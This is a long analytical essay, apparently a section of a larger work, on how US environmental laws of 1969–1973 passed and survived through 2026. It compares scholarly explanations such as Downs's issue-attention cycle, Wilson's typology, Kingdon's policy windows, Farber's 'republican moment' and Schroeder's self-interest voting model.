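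The new organizations were not solely responsible for these results. Anthony Roisman, who argued the Calvert Cliffs case, was in private practice, not at EDF or NRDC. Even before NEPA, judges had become more willing to question agencies. In 1966 an appeals court let a church group challenge a television station's license on behalf of viewers, and the founders of the Center for Law and Social Policy cited that ruling when they asked Ford for money. Determined plaintiffs would probably have tested NEPA without the new organizations, but they would have had less money, fewer lawyers and less experience.

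### The case against relying on lawyers

Sabin later developed his research into a book, *Public Citizens* (2021). According to *Beyond “Big Government”*, a review in the Michigan Law Review, he argues that Nader and his allies attacked government so persistently that they unwittingly undermined public confidence in it. Although they hoped to make agencies serve the public better, he thinks they helped weaken the activist government that liberals had built since the 1930s.

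He had also questioned how close the lawyers were to the public they claimed to represent. According to a review on the legal scholarship website Jotwell, he found in a 2015 article that the lawyers assumed they could speak for the public and sought change only within the existing establishment. Ford's conditions encouraged this. An organization that depended on one foundation and a board of eminent lawyers had little need to recruit members or win arguments at public meetings.

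Critics also complain that the lawsuits made it harder for government to do anything, including good things. *Beyond “Big Government”* points out that procedures such as NEPA's burden harmful and helpful projects alike, including projects needed to avert disaster. For example, neighbors can use an impact statement against a wind farm, just as opponents used one against a dam.

By 1976 Caldwell had already heard complaints that impact statements were being misused, and he replied in *The National Environmental Policy Act* that their value in educating officials and reforming their procedures greatly outweighed any abuse. The Calvert Cliffs judges had responded to the charge of delay by arguing that a pause while builders can still change a plant costs far less than rebuilding it afterwards, and that once the plant is complete, people will usually put up with the damage. This is a good defense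 of early review, but not of lawsuits that last for years. The Alaska pipeline case held up construction for more than three years, until Congress passed a law in 1973 to let it proceed.

The charge about ties to the public is only partly fair. EDF and NRDC began as small professional offices, so they had no mass following to lose. Some of the most important cases also began with local opposition, including the Storm King case, in which hikers, towns and fishing groups opposed the plant. A fairer criticism is that success in court gave the organizations little reason to build a following later.

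Sabin's claim about public confidence is the hardest to test. The Vietnam War and Watergate also lowered trust in government during these years, and a history of one movement can't separate the movement's influence from theirs. The legal historian Arthur McEvoy (2013), in *Environmental Law and the Collapse of New Deal Constitutionalism*, also disputes the idea that these lawyers turned against the liberal state. According to Sabin's summary, McEvoy regards citizen suits and judicial review as inventions of the New Deal, and environmental law as its "crowning achievement".

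## What lasted after public attention fell, 1972–2026

Americans became less alarmed about pollution after the spring of 1970. In *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that most domestic problems suddenly become prominent, stay prominent for a short time and then fade from public attention, though still largely unresolved. He called this the "issue-attention cycle" and divided it into five stages.

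| Stage | What happens, according to Downs | The American case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pre-problem | Conditions are bad and some experts are worried, but most people pay little attention | Only 17 percent made pollution a priority in 1965 |
| 2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | Dramatic events alarm the public, which expects a quick solution | Santa Barbara, Earth Day and the 1975 deadline for cars |
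| 3. Realizing the cost | People learn that a solution is expensive and that many of them benefit from what causes the problem | Missed deadlines and the oil crisis of 1973–74 |
| 4. Gradual decline of interest | Some people feel discouraged, threatened or bored, and a new problem takes over | Inflation, energy and unemployment |
| 5. Post-problem | Attention stays low, with occasional revivals, but the new agencies and programs remain | The EPA and the laws it enforces |

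Downs thought in 1972 that the environment was about halfway through its cycle of public attention. He expected interest in it to fade more slowly than interest in most problems, partly because pollution threatens nearly everyone and partly because the public could blame it on a few companies.

The polls of the 1970s support him on attention but not on concern. When the Harris poll asked people to name the biggest problems facing them, the share who mentioned pollution fell sharply after 1970. But when Harris asked directly about air pollution, the share calling it "very serious" rose from 34 percent in 1973 to 66 percent in late 1976. In another survey, in 1977, 47 percent of Americans said the country was spending too little on the environment, and only 11 percent said too much. Resources, which collected these figures, also found limits to this support. In the summer of 1977, people favored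 laxer air pollution laws, by 48 percent to 41, if that meant more coal.

Downs also wrote that new institutions "almost always persist" after the public loses interest. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested a version of this claim by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organization. In policy areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, this activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. They could not test the claim for environmental policy because its peak came in the last decade of their data. They counted 11 environmental changes in the 1960s and 22 from 1970 to mid-1982. Only 6 of the 22 created new organizations, and most of the others reorganized existing ones. These counts do not measure enforcement.

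### Three tests in Congress, 1972–1977

Congress overrode Nixon's veto of the Clean Water Act in October 1972, after the drop in the Harris figures. The lopsided vote is weaker evidence of lasting public pressure than it looks, because members had other reasons to cast it. The election was 20 days away, and the law offered billions of dollars for sewage treatment plants. Nixon objected to that spending, but towns and construction firms stood to gain a great deal from it, so the bill had organized beneficiaries that clean air lacked. Nixon then withheld about half the money. New York City sued, and in 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA had to make all of it available.

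The Endangered Species Act passed its final House vote in 1973 by 355 to 4, and probably few members expected it to stop a large project. In 1978 the Supreme Court used it to halt the Tellico dam in Tennessee because the dam would destroy the habitat of the snail darter, a small fish. The dam was nearly finished, and a NEPA lawsuit had already delayed it. Congress exempted the dam in 1979 but kept the act.

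The hardest test was the 1977 revision of the Clean Air Act, because by then businesses were better organized politically. In August 1971 Lewis Powell, the lawyer who had advised the Ford Foundation on its grants, wrote a memorandum to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urging companies to organize. Chief executives soon founded the Business Roundtable to lobby for large companies as a group. Car dealers and shopping-center developers, who had not lobbied on the 1970 bill, lobbied on this one. Schroeder (2009), in *Global Warming and the Problem of Policy Innovation*, cites the political scientist David Vogel's judgment that the 1977 bill was the most aggressively lobbied that Congress had approved in at least 25 years. The United Auto Workers union, which had paid Earth Day's postage, sided with the car makers.

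The companies won more time. Congress delayed the hydrocarbon limits from 1975 to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limits to 1981, though both still required a cut of about 90 percent. It both delayed and weakened the nitrogen oxide limit, which now required a cut of about 75 percent. Cities also got more time to meet the health standards. But Congress wrote the protection of already clean air into the statute, even though a coalition of business groups formed specifically for this bill had made keeping it out their main aim.

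Supporters of the act could hold out partly because the law was already in force. The car makers could have won in 1970 if Congress had done nothing, but in 1977 they were about to build cars that would be illegal unless Congress changed the limits. Their need for a new bill gave the act's supporters bargaining power.

### Reagan's attempted retreat

By 1980 environmentalists were on the defensive. Sports Illustrated's *Whither the Earth* (1980) reported that their organizations were having trouble raising money and that reporters could no longer easily get environmental stories onto the front page. Ronald Reagan, who won the presidency that year, had campaigned against "environmental extremists". According to the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise and Fall of Ecological Economics*, he appointed opponents of environmental regulation to run the EPA, the Interior Department and the Forest Service,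 and ordered a cost-benefit test for every major regulation.

The order applied only as far as existing law allowed, and Muskie's health standards did not allow costs to be considered. A president could cut the EPA's budget and slow its enforcement, but he needed Congress to relax those standards to save companies money. In 1982 John Dingell, who had sponsored NEPA in the House and represented a car-making district near Detroit, backed a bill to loosen the Clean Air Act. The bill stalled in committee. The following year Reagan's first EPA administrator, Anne Gorsuch, resigned during a congressional investigation of the agency's toxic-waste program, and William Ruckelshaus returned to replace her.

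Congress later renewed the laws and often strengthened them. Schroeder cites Richard Lazarus's list of six laws that Congress substantially amended during the 1980s, including those on clean water, drinking water and hazardous waste. In 1987 Congress passed a water bill over Reagan's veto, as it had earlier over Nixon's.

Klyza and Sousa argue in *Beyond Gridlock in American Environmental Policy* that deadlock in Congress has frozen the early laws in place, since a Congress that cannot pass new environmental laws cannot easily repeal old ones. Their argument is convincing for the years after 1990, but it does not explain 1977 or the 1980s, when Congress regularly passed environmental bills and could have passed weaker ones.

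In that earlier period the laws survived because several kinds of support reinforced one another. Precise wording limited what officials could do on their own, and citizen suits made it risky for them to ignore that wording. EDF, NRDC and similar groups had lawyers and lobbyists who kept working after reporters had moved on. Loewentheil (2013), in *The Past and Future Politics of U.S. Environmental Reforms*, credits such groups with protecting the early laws from political attack, although he criticizes them in other respects. The public mattered even when it was paying little attention, because an open attack could revive its interest; the Sierra Club's membership roughly doubled in the early 1980s. The evidence is clearest for the role of the wording, because it separates what Reagan could do alone from what required Congress.

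### The climate bill of 2009–2010

The professional groups were much less successful when they tried to pass a new law. In 2007 several of them, including EDF and NRDC, joined large companies in the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to promote a "cap and trade" law. The government would cap total carbon emissions and issue permits that companies could trade. For example, two power plants might each have to cut a ton of emissions, which would cost one plant $10 and the other $50. The first plant could instead cut two tons for $20 and sell its spare permit to the second for, say, $30. Emissions would fall by the same amount, but the total cost would be $20 instead of $60.

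USCAP published a detailed plan in January 2009, and the House passed a climate bill in June by 219 to 212. Opponents then ran advertisements, and protesters from the conservative Tea Party movement confronted Democrats at local meetings that summer. Senate compromises collapsed one after another. In July 2010 Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up on passing a bill because no version came close to the 60 votes needed to end debate.

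In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the political scientist Theda Skocpol blames how the campaign was run. USCAP negotiated with companies and members of Congress and bought advertising, but did not build a movement that could pressure politicians across the country. She contrasts USCAP with the health reform campaign, which had organized supporters in many states and got its bill through the same Congress. Loewentheil adds that Obama made health care his priority because he thought the public cared more about it, so the organizing may have won over the president too.

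The recession is the most common rival explanation. Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013) cites research showing that Google searches for "global warming" fell in states where unemployment was rising. Skocpol accepts that the recession pushed climate down the list of public concerns. But it also pushed health care down, and health reform still passed.

Senate rules and regional interests are more serious alternatives to her explanation. Health reform got exactly 60 votes in the Senate in December 2009, all from Democrats and their independent allies. The climate bill could not count on Democrats from states that produced coal or oil, so it needed Republicans, who had turned against it. Skocpol herself calls the failure "quite unsurprising" on these grounds. Because the health bill did not need Republican votes, comparing the two bills can't show that better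 organizing would have saved the climate bill. Organizing in coal states might have changed a few senators' minds, but nobody tried it on a large enough scale to find out.

NEPA shows that insiders can sometimes pass an important law with almost no public campaign. Jackson succeeded because the industries with the most to lose weren't paying attention. In 2009, however, energy companies were watching every draft of the climate bill, and a quiet deal that depended on Republican votes was very vulnerable once Republican voters had turned hostile.

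Schroeder had anticipated much of this in an essay that he gave as a lecture in 2008 and published just before the House vote. He argued that the laws of the early 1970s had depended on a public that felt the problem was urgent, a solution that looked workable, and weak opposition. People then saw pollution as a threat to their own health. The moon landing had persuaded them that American technology could solve almost anything, and they expected industry to pay.

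Climate change had few of these advantages. In 1990, 30 percent of Americans told Gallup that they worried about it a great deal, and by 2008 only 37 percent did. Ansolabehere and Konisky report that more than 80 percent worried at least a fair amount about air pollution, water pollution and toxic waste, but in most years only about 55 percent worried that much about global warming. Cuts in emissions would also take decades to show results, while drivers would notice higher gasoline prices at once. Better organizing could have addressed some of these problems, but it could not have made the climate respond faster.

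### The party split

Schroeder also thought that growing partisanship would make it difficult to repeat the override of 1972. Environmental votes since then bear him out.

| Measure | House | Senate | Party division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average environmental bill of the 1970s | 331–30 | 76–5 | Large majorities of both parties in favor |
| Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 | 401–25 | 89–10 | Large majorities of both parties in favor |
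| Climate bill, 2009 | 219–212 | No vote | 8 Republicans in favor, 44 Democrats against |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | 220–207 | 51–50 | No Republicans in favor |
| Partial repeal of that act, 2025 | 218–214 | 51–50 | No Democrats in favor |

In the 1970s, an average of 30 House members opposed each measure. Even if all of them had been Republicans, they would have made up only about a fifth of the party's members. Final votes don't show earlier disagreements, such as the close vote on the 1975 car deadline. The last two measures also covered taxes and health care, so the votes on them partly reflect party loyalty on other issues.

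Voters had split as well. In a 2007 poll that Schroeder cites, 92 percent of liberal Democrats but only 54 percent of conservative Republicans said the earth was warming. Moderates in the two parties were much closer, at 83 and 78 percent. Schroeder thinks primary elections magnify the division, because most House seats are safe for one party and the most committed voters choose that party's candidate. More information might not narrow the divide. Democrats with college degrees were more likely than other Democrats to blame human activity for warming, but Republicans with degrees were less likely than other Republicans to do so.

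The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 makes it harder to argue that climate laws need a mass movement. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, negotiated its final form in private. Young activists had helped make climate a priority for Democrats, but no crowds like those of 1970 preceded the vote. The act paid companies and households to use clean energy, so it created organized groups that benefited, rather than the organized losers that a cap on emissions would have created. Democrats also passed it under budget rules that require only a simple majority in the Senate.

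Republicans used the same rules in July 2025 to repeal much of it. They ended the tax credits for electric cars that September and set early cutoffs for wind and solar projects, although many of the subsidized factories were in Republican districts. They kept more of the support for nuclear power and batteries. The Clean Air Act is harder to repeal because doing so would normally take 60 votes in the Senate.

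### The laws in 2025 and 2026

All four laws of 1969–1973 remain in force, but courts and agencies have narrowed two of them considerably. In 2023 Congress set page limits and deadlines for NEPA's impact statements as part of a deal on the federal debt. The Supreme Court went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025). A federal agency had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah, and an appeals court had faulted the agency for not studying the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The justices reversed that ruling 8–0. Judges had used NEPA to supervise agencies closely after *Calvert Cliffs*, but the majority held that they should give agencies substantial deference on how much detail a statement needs, and that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects.

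In 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that NEPA created, withdrew its government-wide rules for impact statements. The rules dated from 1978. Agencies still have to write the statements, but each now follows its own procedures.

Whether the Clean Air Act covers climate change is in dispute. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the act. Two years later the EPA found that these gases threaten public health and welfare, which obliged it to regulate them in new cars. The agency repealed this "endangerment finding" in February 2026, and opponents sued within days.

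The case has moved slowly. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit decided in April to deal with preliminary motions before scheduling the main arguments. Menton, who opposes the finding, suspects the judges of stalling until a new president takes office. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that a panel refused on 5 October to suspend the repeal while a group of young plaintiffs challenged it. The order did not decide whether the repeal was lawful.

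The EPA has begun to apply similar reasoning to power plants. Mondaq's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) explains that a rule published in September removed the 2024 carbon limits for existing coal plants and some of those for new plants, mainly on grounds of cost and feasibility. A second proposal would remove the remaining federal limits on greenhouse gases from power plants under the same section of the act. Neither would repeal the older standards for pollutants such as soot and carbon monoxide.

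California's right to set stricter emission limits for cars, which Congress preserved in 1967, is also in dispute. It depends on EPA waivers, and in 2025 Republicans revoked three of them under a law that lets Congress cancel recent regulations by a simple majority, avoiding the Senate's 60-vote rule. The EPA has since sent Congress more waivers. Setty (2026) reports in *Fuel Groups Say Courts Must Stay Out Of Calif. Waiver Fight* that oil and gas groups asked the D.C. Circuit in November to reverse preliminary injunctions in a dispute over that move.

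Members of both parties want to make permits easier to get for new projects, including power lines and wind farms. In December 2025 the House voted 221 to 196 for the SPEED Act, which would narrow the range of effects that NEPA reviews must cover and give opponents only 150 days to sue. Eleven Democrats voted for it. Like the climate bill of 2009, it would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

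## How scholars explained the laws, 1980–2014

The climate bill of 2009 failed much as Olson's theory would predict, because the energy companies were organized and most of the people who stood to benefit were not. The people who benefited from the laws of 1969–1973 were just as scattered, yet those laws passed by huge margins. From 1980 on, political scientists and legal scholars offered several explanations, which differ mainly over how unorganized people got what they wanted.

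### Entrepreneurs and inattentive voters

The political scientist James Q. Wilson began with the theory of "capture", which holds that industries come to control the agencies that regulate them. Melnick, in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, describes an early version by Marver Bernstein, who argued in 1955 that most regulatory laws follow a short burst of public anger. When the anger fades, the agency still has to deal with the companies every day, so it avoids conflict and eventually gives in. Melnick adds that the reformers of the 1960s and 1970s knew this theory. They wrote strict deadlines and citizen suits into environmental laws partly to keep the new agencies from being captured.

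Wilson doubted that capture was as common as economists claimed. According to Contemporary Thinkers' summary of *The Politics of Regulation*, the book he edited in 1980, he sent students to study how government agencies set and enforced their policies. In the last chapter he developed his own theory, which sorted policies by who gains and who loses. The examples below come from a Stanford University teaching slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

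| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing a tax loophole) |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics (spending on rivers and harbors) | Majoritarian politics (higher welfare payments) |

A clean air law belongs in the same category as a law that closes a tax loophole. Wilson thought such a law could pass if a skilled entrepreneur took it up, exploited a scandal or crisis, put the opponents on the defensive and tied the bill to values nearly everyone shared. The entrepreneur doesn't have to organize the beneficiaries, which avoids Olson's problem. Wilson mainly credited legislators and their staff, although an outsider such as Ralph Nader can also be the entrepreneur.

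Melnick draws on another political scientist, Douglas Arnold, to explain why legislators worry about voters who are not paying attention, whom Arnold called "inattentive publics". Suppose a senator votes to give the car makers two more years. Even if nobody at home notices, a critic could call it a vote for dirty air, a newspaper could print the charge, and a challenger could use it in an advertisement the next year. A senator who foresees this may vote against the companies even though no constituent has written to him. Arnold thought Nader had stirred up voters often enough that he no longer needed to do it each time. The "Dirty Dozen" list worked the same way, which helps explain how a $50,000 campaign could worry members who were not on the list.

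*The Nation Tackles Air and Water Pollution* adds that the leading political entrepreneurs of 1970 took up environmental laws partly because they wanted to be president. A politician who needs votes from the whole country looks for issues with broad and visible benefits, while a member of Congress from a single district can do well by serving a local industry.

But ambitious sponsors had been promoting environmental bills for years. James Murray had proposed his council in 1959 and Muskie had run his subcommittee since 1963, so Wilson's theory alone doesn't explain why they succeeded around 1970. Melnick points to changes in American politics, but some came too late to explain the laws of 1970. Congressional subcommittees, for example, gained much of their independence only in the early 1970s. Divided government fits the dates better, because Nixon took office in January 1969 with Democrats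 in control of Congress, and each party wanted to keep the other from claiming a popular issue as its own.

### Windows and bursts of attention

John Kingdon put more weight on timing. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that flow largely separately: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists work on, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. A proposal has a good chance of becoming law when all three meet. He called this moment a policy window and thought it usually closed quickly, so policy entrepreneurs needed to have a proposal ready.

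NEPA fits this description well. Experts had been proposing an environmental council for ten years, and Udall had suggested his "environmental checkpoints" six months before the Santa Barbara spill. When public concern rose and two senators began competing over the issue, Jackson's staff had many existing ideas to draw on. The clean air law fits less well. House members and then Eagleton pressed for the 1975 car deadline in the middle of 1970, when the window was already open, so the opportunity seems to have made the proposal more ambitious.

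Kingdon would credit both the public and the experts, because in his theory neither could have gotten the law passed alone. The theory is hard to test, because a historian can find a problem, a proposal and a favorable public mood behind any law that passed. A proper test would also have to count the times when Congress had a similar opportunity and passed nothing. Kingdon's own evidence came mostly from interviews about health and transportation policy in the late 1970s, so it cannot establish what happened in 1970.

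In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tracked press coverage and congressional hearings over decades and found that many policies barely changed for years and then changed suddenly. In the quiet periods, a few officials, legislators and companies controlled an issue, and outsiders accepted their view of it. Change came when critics spread a different view and took the dispute to other committees, agencies or courts.

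Pesticides were one of their cases. For years the Department of Agriculture and the farm committees in Congress had treated pesticides mainly as a way to grow more food. Carson described them as poisons, EDF's scientists took that argument to court, and in December 1970 the new EPA took over pesticide approval from the Department of Agriculture. In this account, public attention and insiders' choice of which institutions to appeal to reinforce each other.

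Baumgartner and Jones's long series are better evidence than a single case because they show quiet years as well as busy ones. But hearing counts measure attention, not the content of a law. The same burst of attention in 1970 could have produced another mild air act, and their theory does not explain why Congress chose a 90 percent cut.

### The republican moment

The legal scholar Daniel Farber gave ordinary citizens a much larger role. In *Politics and Procedure in Environmental Law* (1992), he suggested that the laws came from a "republican moment". The name refers to civic republicanism, a political tradition in which citizens put the common good ahead of their own interests, not to the Republican Party. Farber borrowed the two-part definition, which Schroeder quotes, from the legal scholar James Pope. In a republican moment, many people take part in politics through social movements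 and voluntary associations, and they argue in moral terms about the common good.

Earth Day was Farber's main example. Lazarus (2003), in *A Different Kind of "Republican Moment" in Environmental Law*, quotes his figures of 20 million people, more than 2,000 colleges, 10,000 schools and 2,000 communities. These figures are relevant only to the first half of the definition. They do not show whether the participants, many of them schoolchildren, were thinking of the common good. A parent, for example, might have gone because she worried about the air her own child breathed.

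Farber relied heavily on an argument by elimination. He thought interest group theory could not explain the laws, and concluded that something other than self-interest must have been responsible. The argument fails if self-interest could have produced the laws.

Lazarus reports that Farber also softened his claim, warning that talk of a "moment" could wrongly suggest that the public was otherwise apathetic. Farber preferred a continuum, with Earth Day as the highest peak and smaller peaks after disasters such as the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. This makes the laws of 1972 and 1973 easier to explain, because some pressure would have remained after Earth Day. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because an advocate can find a peak of some size before almost any law.

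Lazarus amended the account in two ways. First, he explained more fully why environmental laws need unusual conditions to pass. Their costs and benefits often fall in different places and at different times. Suppose a power plant in Ohio has to install expensive equipment this year so that lakes in New York can recover over the next thirty. The plant's owner knows the cost and can lobby now. Those who will enjoy the lakes live in another state, some are not yet born, and scientists can't say exactly how much the lakes will improve. The American system also makes it much easier to block a law than to pass one.

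Second, he stressed that the two parties competed for credit. While the country was divided over Vietnam and civil rights, the environment offered politicians a cause that people on both sides could support. He left open whether they acted from conviction or self-interest, but one of his examples points to self-interest. In 1974 Senator Norris Cotton reluctantly voted for a drinking water law that he was not persuaded was right, because the public had made it embarrassing to oppose. He said that voting against it was like voting against "home and mother".

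The title of Lazarus's article is a pun, because by 2003 the Republican Party controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress. He feared that this different kind of "Republican moment" would test the environmental laws. If the laws of the 1970s depended on competition between the parties, strong public concern may achieve much less when only one party wants the credit.

### Schroeder's reply

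In 1998, Schroeder set out to show that self-interested citizens could have brought about the laws. He first had to define self-interest, because if it meant whatever satisfies people, it would fit any behavior and explain nothing. His narrowest version, "material egoism", covers only money and things with a money value, such as not having to buy bottled water. A broader version adds pleasures that a person experiences directly, such as the calm of a seashore or the glow of working on a winning campaign, but excludes the satisfaction of knowing that someone else is better off.

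He then argued that environmentalists' most important contribution was voting, not joining organizations. To analyze it, he used an equation that William Riker and Peter Ordeshook had published in 1968:

*R* = *pb* − *c* + *d*

Here *R* is what a person gains by voting. As in Olson's problem, *p* is the chance that her action decides the outcome, *b* is what she gains if her side wins, and *c* is what she gives up to act, in this case mostly time. The new term, *d*, is whatever she gets from voting itself, no matter who wins.

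Suppose a cleaner environment is worth $1,000 to a voter, her vote has a one in a million chance of deciding the election, and voting takes $5 worth of her time. Then *pb* is a tenth of a cent, so voting leaves her almost $5 worse off unless *d* makes up the difference. Even if *b* rose to $100,000, *pb* would be only 10 cents.

Schroeder thought *b* rose a great deal during the 1960s, partly because incomes grew and partly because people were learning that pollution could make them ill. They read about links between car exhaust, smog and disease in California, fish dying in New Jersey's Passaic River, and radioactive contamination in rivers in Colorado and New Mexico. But he acknowledged that a larger *b* does not help if people still think their own vote makes no difference.

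He therefore looked for ways to raise *p*. Suppose ten families need a well that can be finished only if all ten help dig. Helping costs each family $10, and the well is worth $50 to each. No family can gain by free riding, because there will be no well if any of them stays at home. A family that trusts the others to turn up can therefore expect to gain $40 by helping. He named this the "Ben Franklin" effect, after Franklin's remark that the signers of the Declaration of Independence would have to hang together or hang separately. He thought it could also work in larger groups when success depends on most members.

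Political entrepreneurs have a reason to persuade people that they are in such a situation. If the clean air bill is worth $10 to each of a million people and a winning campaign would cost $2 million, the citizens would gain $8 million more than the campaign cost. Someone could spend part of that gain on organizing them and still leave them better off. If a politician does this, the citizens can reward him or her with votes. Richard Wagner had made a similar point in an early review of Olson's book, and Olson welcomed it in 1971 as an addition to his theory.

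Schroeder found the argument more plausible once it included *d*. Riker and Ordeshook had usually treated *d* as a sense of civic duty, but Schroeder thought it could also be the pleasure of acting with people one likes and respects. If the law will pass whether or not a person votes, she gets *b* either way, so voting is worthwhile whenever *d* is greater than *c*. Environmentalism seemed hopeful and modern at a time of war and riots, and he thought this made the movement attractive to join.

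### Objections to the voting argument

In *Self-Interest, Politics, and the Environment*, a response published alongside the article, the legal scholar Donald Hornstein argued that the free-rider problem remained. He compared the Ben Franklin effect to a "stag hunt", a game in which hunters catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. A few hunters may each feel indispensable, but four or five million voters cannot. If feeling indispensable were what made campaigns succeed, small local ones should have done best, yet Congress stepped in because the states had done too little.

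Hornstein also thought that *d* restored moral motives to the explanation. A voter may enjoy being among environmentalists because she already shares their convictions. Surveys he cited found that people joined environmental organizations because they saw a threat and agreed with the group's ideas. The books and outings offered to members brought in money but did not account for the groups' growth. Concern for one's own health does not easily explain support for the Endangered Species Act either.

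These are good objections to the claim that self-interest got people to the polls, but they are much weaker against a simpler version of the argument that Schroeder also gave. More than 70 million people were going to vote anyway. Once a voter is in the booth, choosing the greener candidate takes no extra time, so even a small preference can decide her choice. A candidate only has to offer what she wants and make sure she knows about it; nobody has to organize her or persuade her that her vote is decisive.

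Arthur Denzau and Michael Munger (1986) modeled three kinds of actors: legislators who want votes, interest groups that have money but no votes, and citizens who have votes but no money to give. A legislator values campaign money only for the votes it can bring in. Suppose a polluter's donation would pay for advertising that wins 2,000 votes, but 10,000 voters would desert the legislator if they learned he had done the polluter a favor. If all of them find out, he loses a net 8,000 votes by accepting the money. If only 500 find out, he gains a net 1,500. In the model's limiting case, where voters fully understand how policies affect them, interest groups have no influence.

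Voters can influence legislators without studying every bill. According to *Denzau and Munger legislators and interest groups*, a set of reading notes on adambrown.info, challengers and reporters have their own reasons to expose a legislator who betrays his constituents. On this view, publicity can matter as much as organization, and interest groups do best with legislators whose voters don't care about the issue.

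The model explains the fight over the car deadline better than it explains NEPA. Few voters understood emission limits, but anyone could understand the accusation that a senator had given polluters more time. Almost no voters had heard of NEPA's section 102, so public opinion could not have constrained how members of Congress voted on it.

### How many environmental votes?

Schroeder tried to estimate how many votes were at stake. In 1972 eleven national environmental groups had 1,127,000 members who paid dues. Since voting takes less effort than joining, he supposed that four times as many people might vote on the issue:

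1,127,000 × 4 = 4,508,000

About 73 million people voted for president in 1968, so this comes to roughly 6 percent of voters. He gives a range of 5 to 7 percent. Nixon won that election by about half a million votes, so he and Muskie had reason to compete for a group of this size.

The estimate's main weakness is that its multiplier of four is assumed, not measured. If it were two, the bloc would be 3 percent. The membership total may also count some people more than once, since a person could belong to several groups, and it dates from two years after the clean air law. Using the 1969 total of 819,000 gives about 3.3 million people, or 4.5 percent. Whichever figure is used, many of the members were probably already loyal to one party and not available to the other.

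Schroeder mentions a higher possible figure for the size of the bloc, the 20 million people who are supposed to have taken part in Earth Day (which was on 22 April, not 25 April as he writes). That would be 27 percent of the 1968 electorate, but perhaps half of the participants were too young to vote. The only direct evidence he offers is a survey in which 15 percent of the public said they would probably not vote for a candidate whose environmental views they disagreed with. That share would have included people who wanted weaker laws, and people often overstate in surveys how much a single issue affects their vote. None of these numbers establishes the size of the bloc, though all of them are large enough to have interested a candidate.

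Schroeder did not claim to have settled the matter. He had no model of how the two sides' efforts balanced out, so he could not explain why industry failed to block the laws. Denzau and Munger's result, that money buys less influence when voters are watching, offers part of an answer, but Schroeder did not show that voters were watching closely enough for it to apply.

He also said he believed environmental laws served defensible principles and not only self-interest. He suspected that the two worked together: self-interest gets people to complain, and debate in Congress turns their complaints into laws that legislators can justify to everyone else. His article establishes only that Farber's argument by elimination fails. Self-interest could have contributed to the laws, so crediting civic virtue requires direct evidence for it.

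### Regional advantage

Johnston also explained the laws by self-interest, but he thought the important division was between regions. Many voters in the older industrial states wanted cleaner surroundings. Businesses and unions there also had a reason to join the environmentalists, because national standards stopped less developed states from undercutting them.

Johnston uses an example to show how a majority of states can impose a wasteful uniform rule on the rest. Cleaning a polluted lake costs $100 in each of three states, but the benefit is $20 in the first state, $110 in the second and $150 in the third. If each state decides for itself, only the second and third clean their lakes, and together they gain $60. If one national rule must cover all three, those two outvote the first and make it spend $100 for a benefit of $20. The three states then lose $20 overall. The majority has an even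 stronger incentive to impose the rule if states that clean up lose factories to states that don't, because the rule removes the first state's advantage.

On this theory, the Clean Air Act set minimum standards that mattered mainly in a minority of states, because most states would have regulated anyway. The Clean Water Act helped industrial and fast-growing areas differently, by using money from taxpayers elsewhere to pay for much of their cleanup. The theory attributes both laws mainly to legislators who served regional interests, with some support from voters who wanted less pollution.

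The best evidence comes from 1977, when Congress amended the statute to protect air that was already clean. The legal scholar Kirsten Engel, whom Hornstein quotes, found that northeastern and midwestern states with dirty air supported the rules, while southern and western states that hoped to attract industry opposed them.

Melnick accepts that regional interests mattered but gives them less weight. He borrows Bruce Yandle's image of "Baptists and bootleggers". Both groups support a ban on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because it shuts down their legal competitors, but the bootleggers did not start the campaign and cannot keep it going alone. Melnick thinks Congress would probably never have considered protecting clean air if the Sierra Club had not won its lawsuit. Some western members also voted for rules that would limit growth in their own districts.

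The votes of 1970 are harder for Johnston to explain. The Senate passed the clean air bill unanimously, so even senators from the states that were supposed to lose from it voted for it. Howard Baker of Tennessee argued for some of its toughest requirements. Southern and western senators may not yet have realized what the law would cost their states, but if so, the bill did not need a regional coalition to pass.

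Johnston and Hornstein also disagree about how much the states had done. Johnston says that states were regulating wherever pollution was a problem, while Hornstein cites a textbook for the claim that only about half of them had water quality standards by 1972. Both could be right if the states without standards were the less polluted ones. The record on air pollution supports Johnston less, because the states had done little under the 1967 act, although cities had made real progress against coal smoke.

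His theory has the advantage of also covering the failure of the 2009 climate bill. A law on carbon emissions would help the few states that rely heavily on hydroelectric and nuclear power but raise costs in the many that burn coal or gas. This would explain why the bill did better in the House, where populous states have more votes, than in the Senate, where every state has two.

### Comparing the accounts

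| Account | Channel credited | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, 1980 | Legislators, staff and outside entrepreneurs who stir latent opinion | Muskie's and Nader's roles in the clean air law | Similar entrepreneurs had failed before 1969 |
| Kingdon, 1984 | Experts and legislators with a proposal ready when public concern rises | Environmental council proposed ten years before NEPA | Easy to apply to any law after it passes |
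| Baumgartner and Jones, 1993 | Public attention, and insiders who move an issue to new committees, agencies or courts | Decades of hearings and press coverage | Does not explain how strict a law will be |
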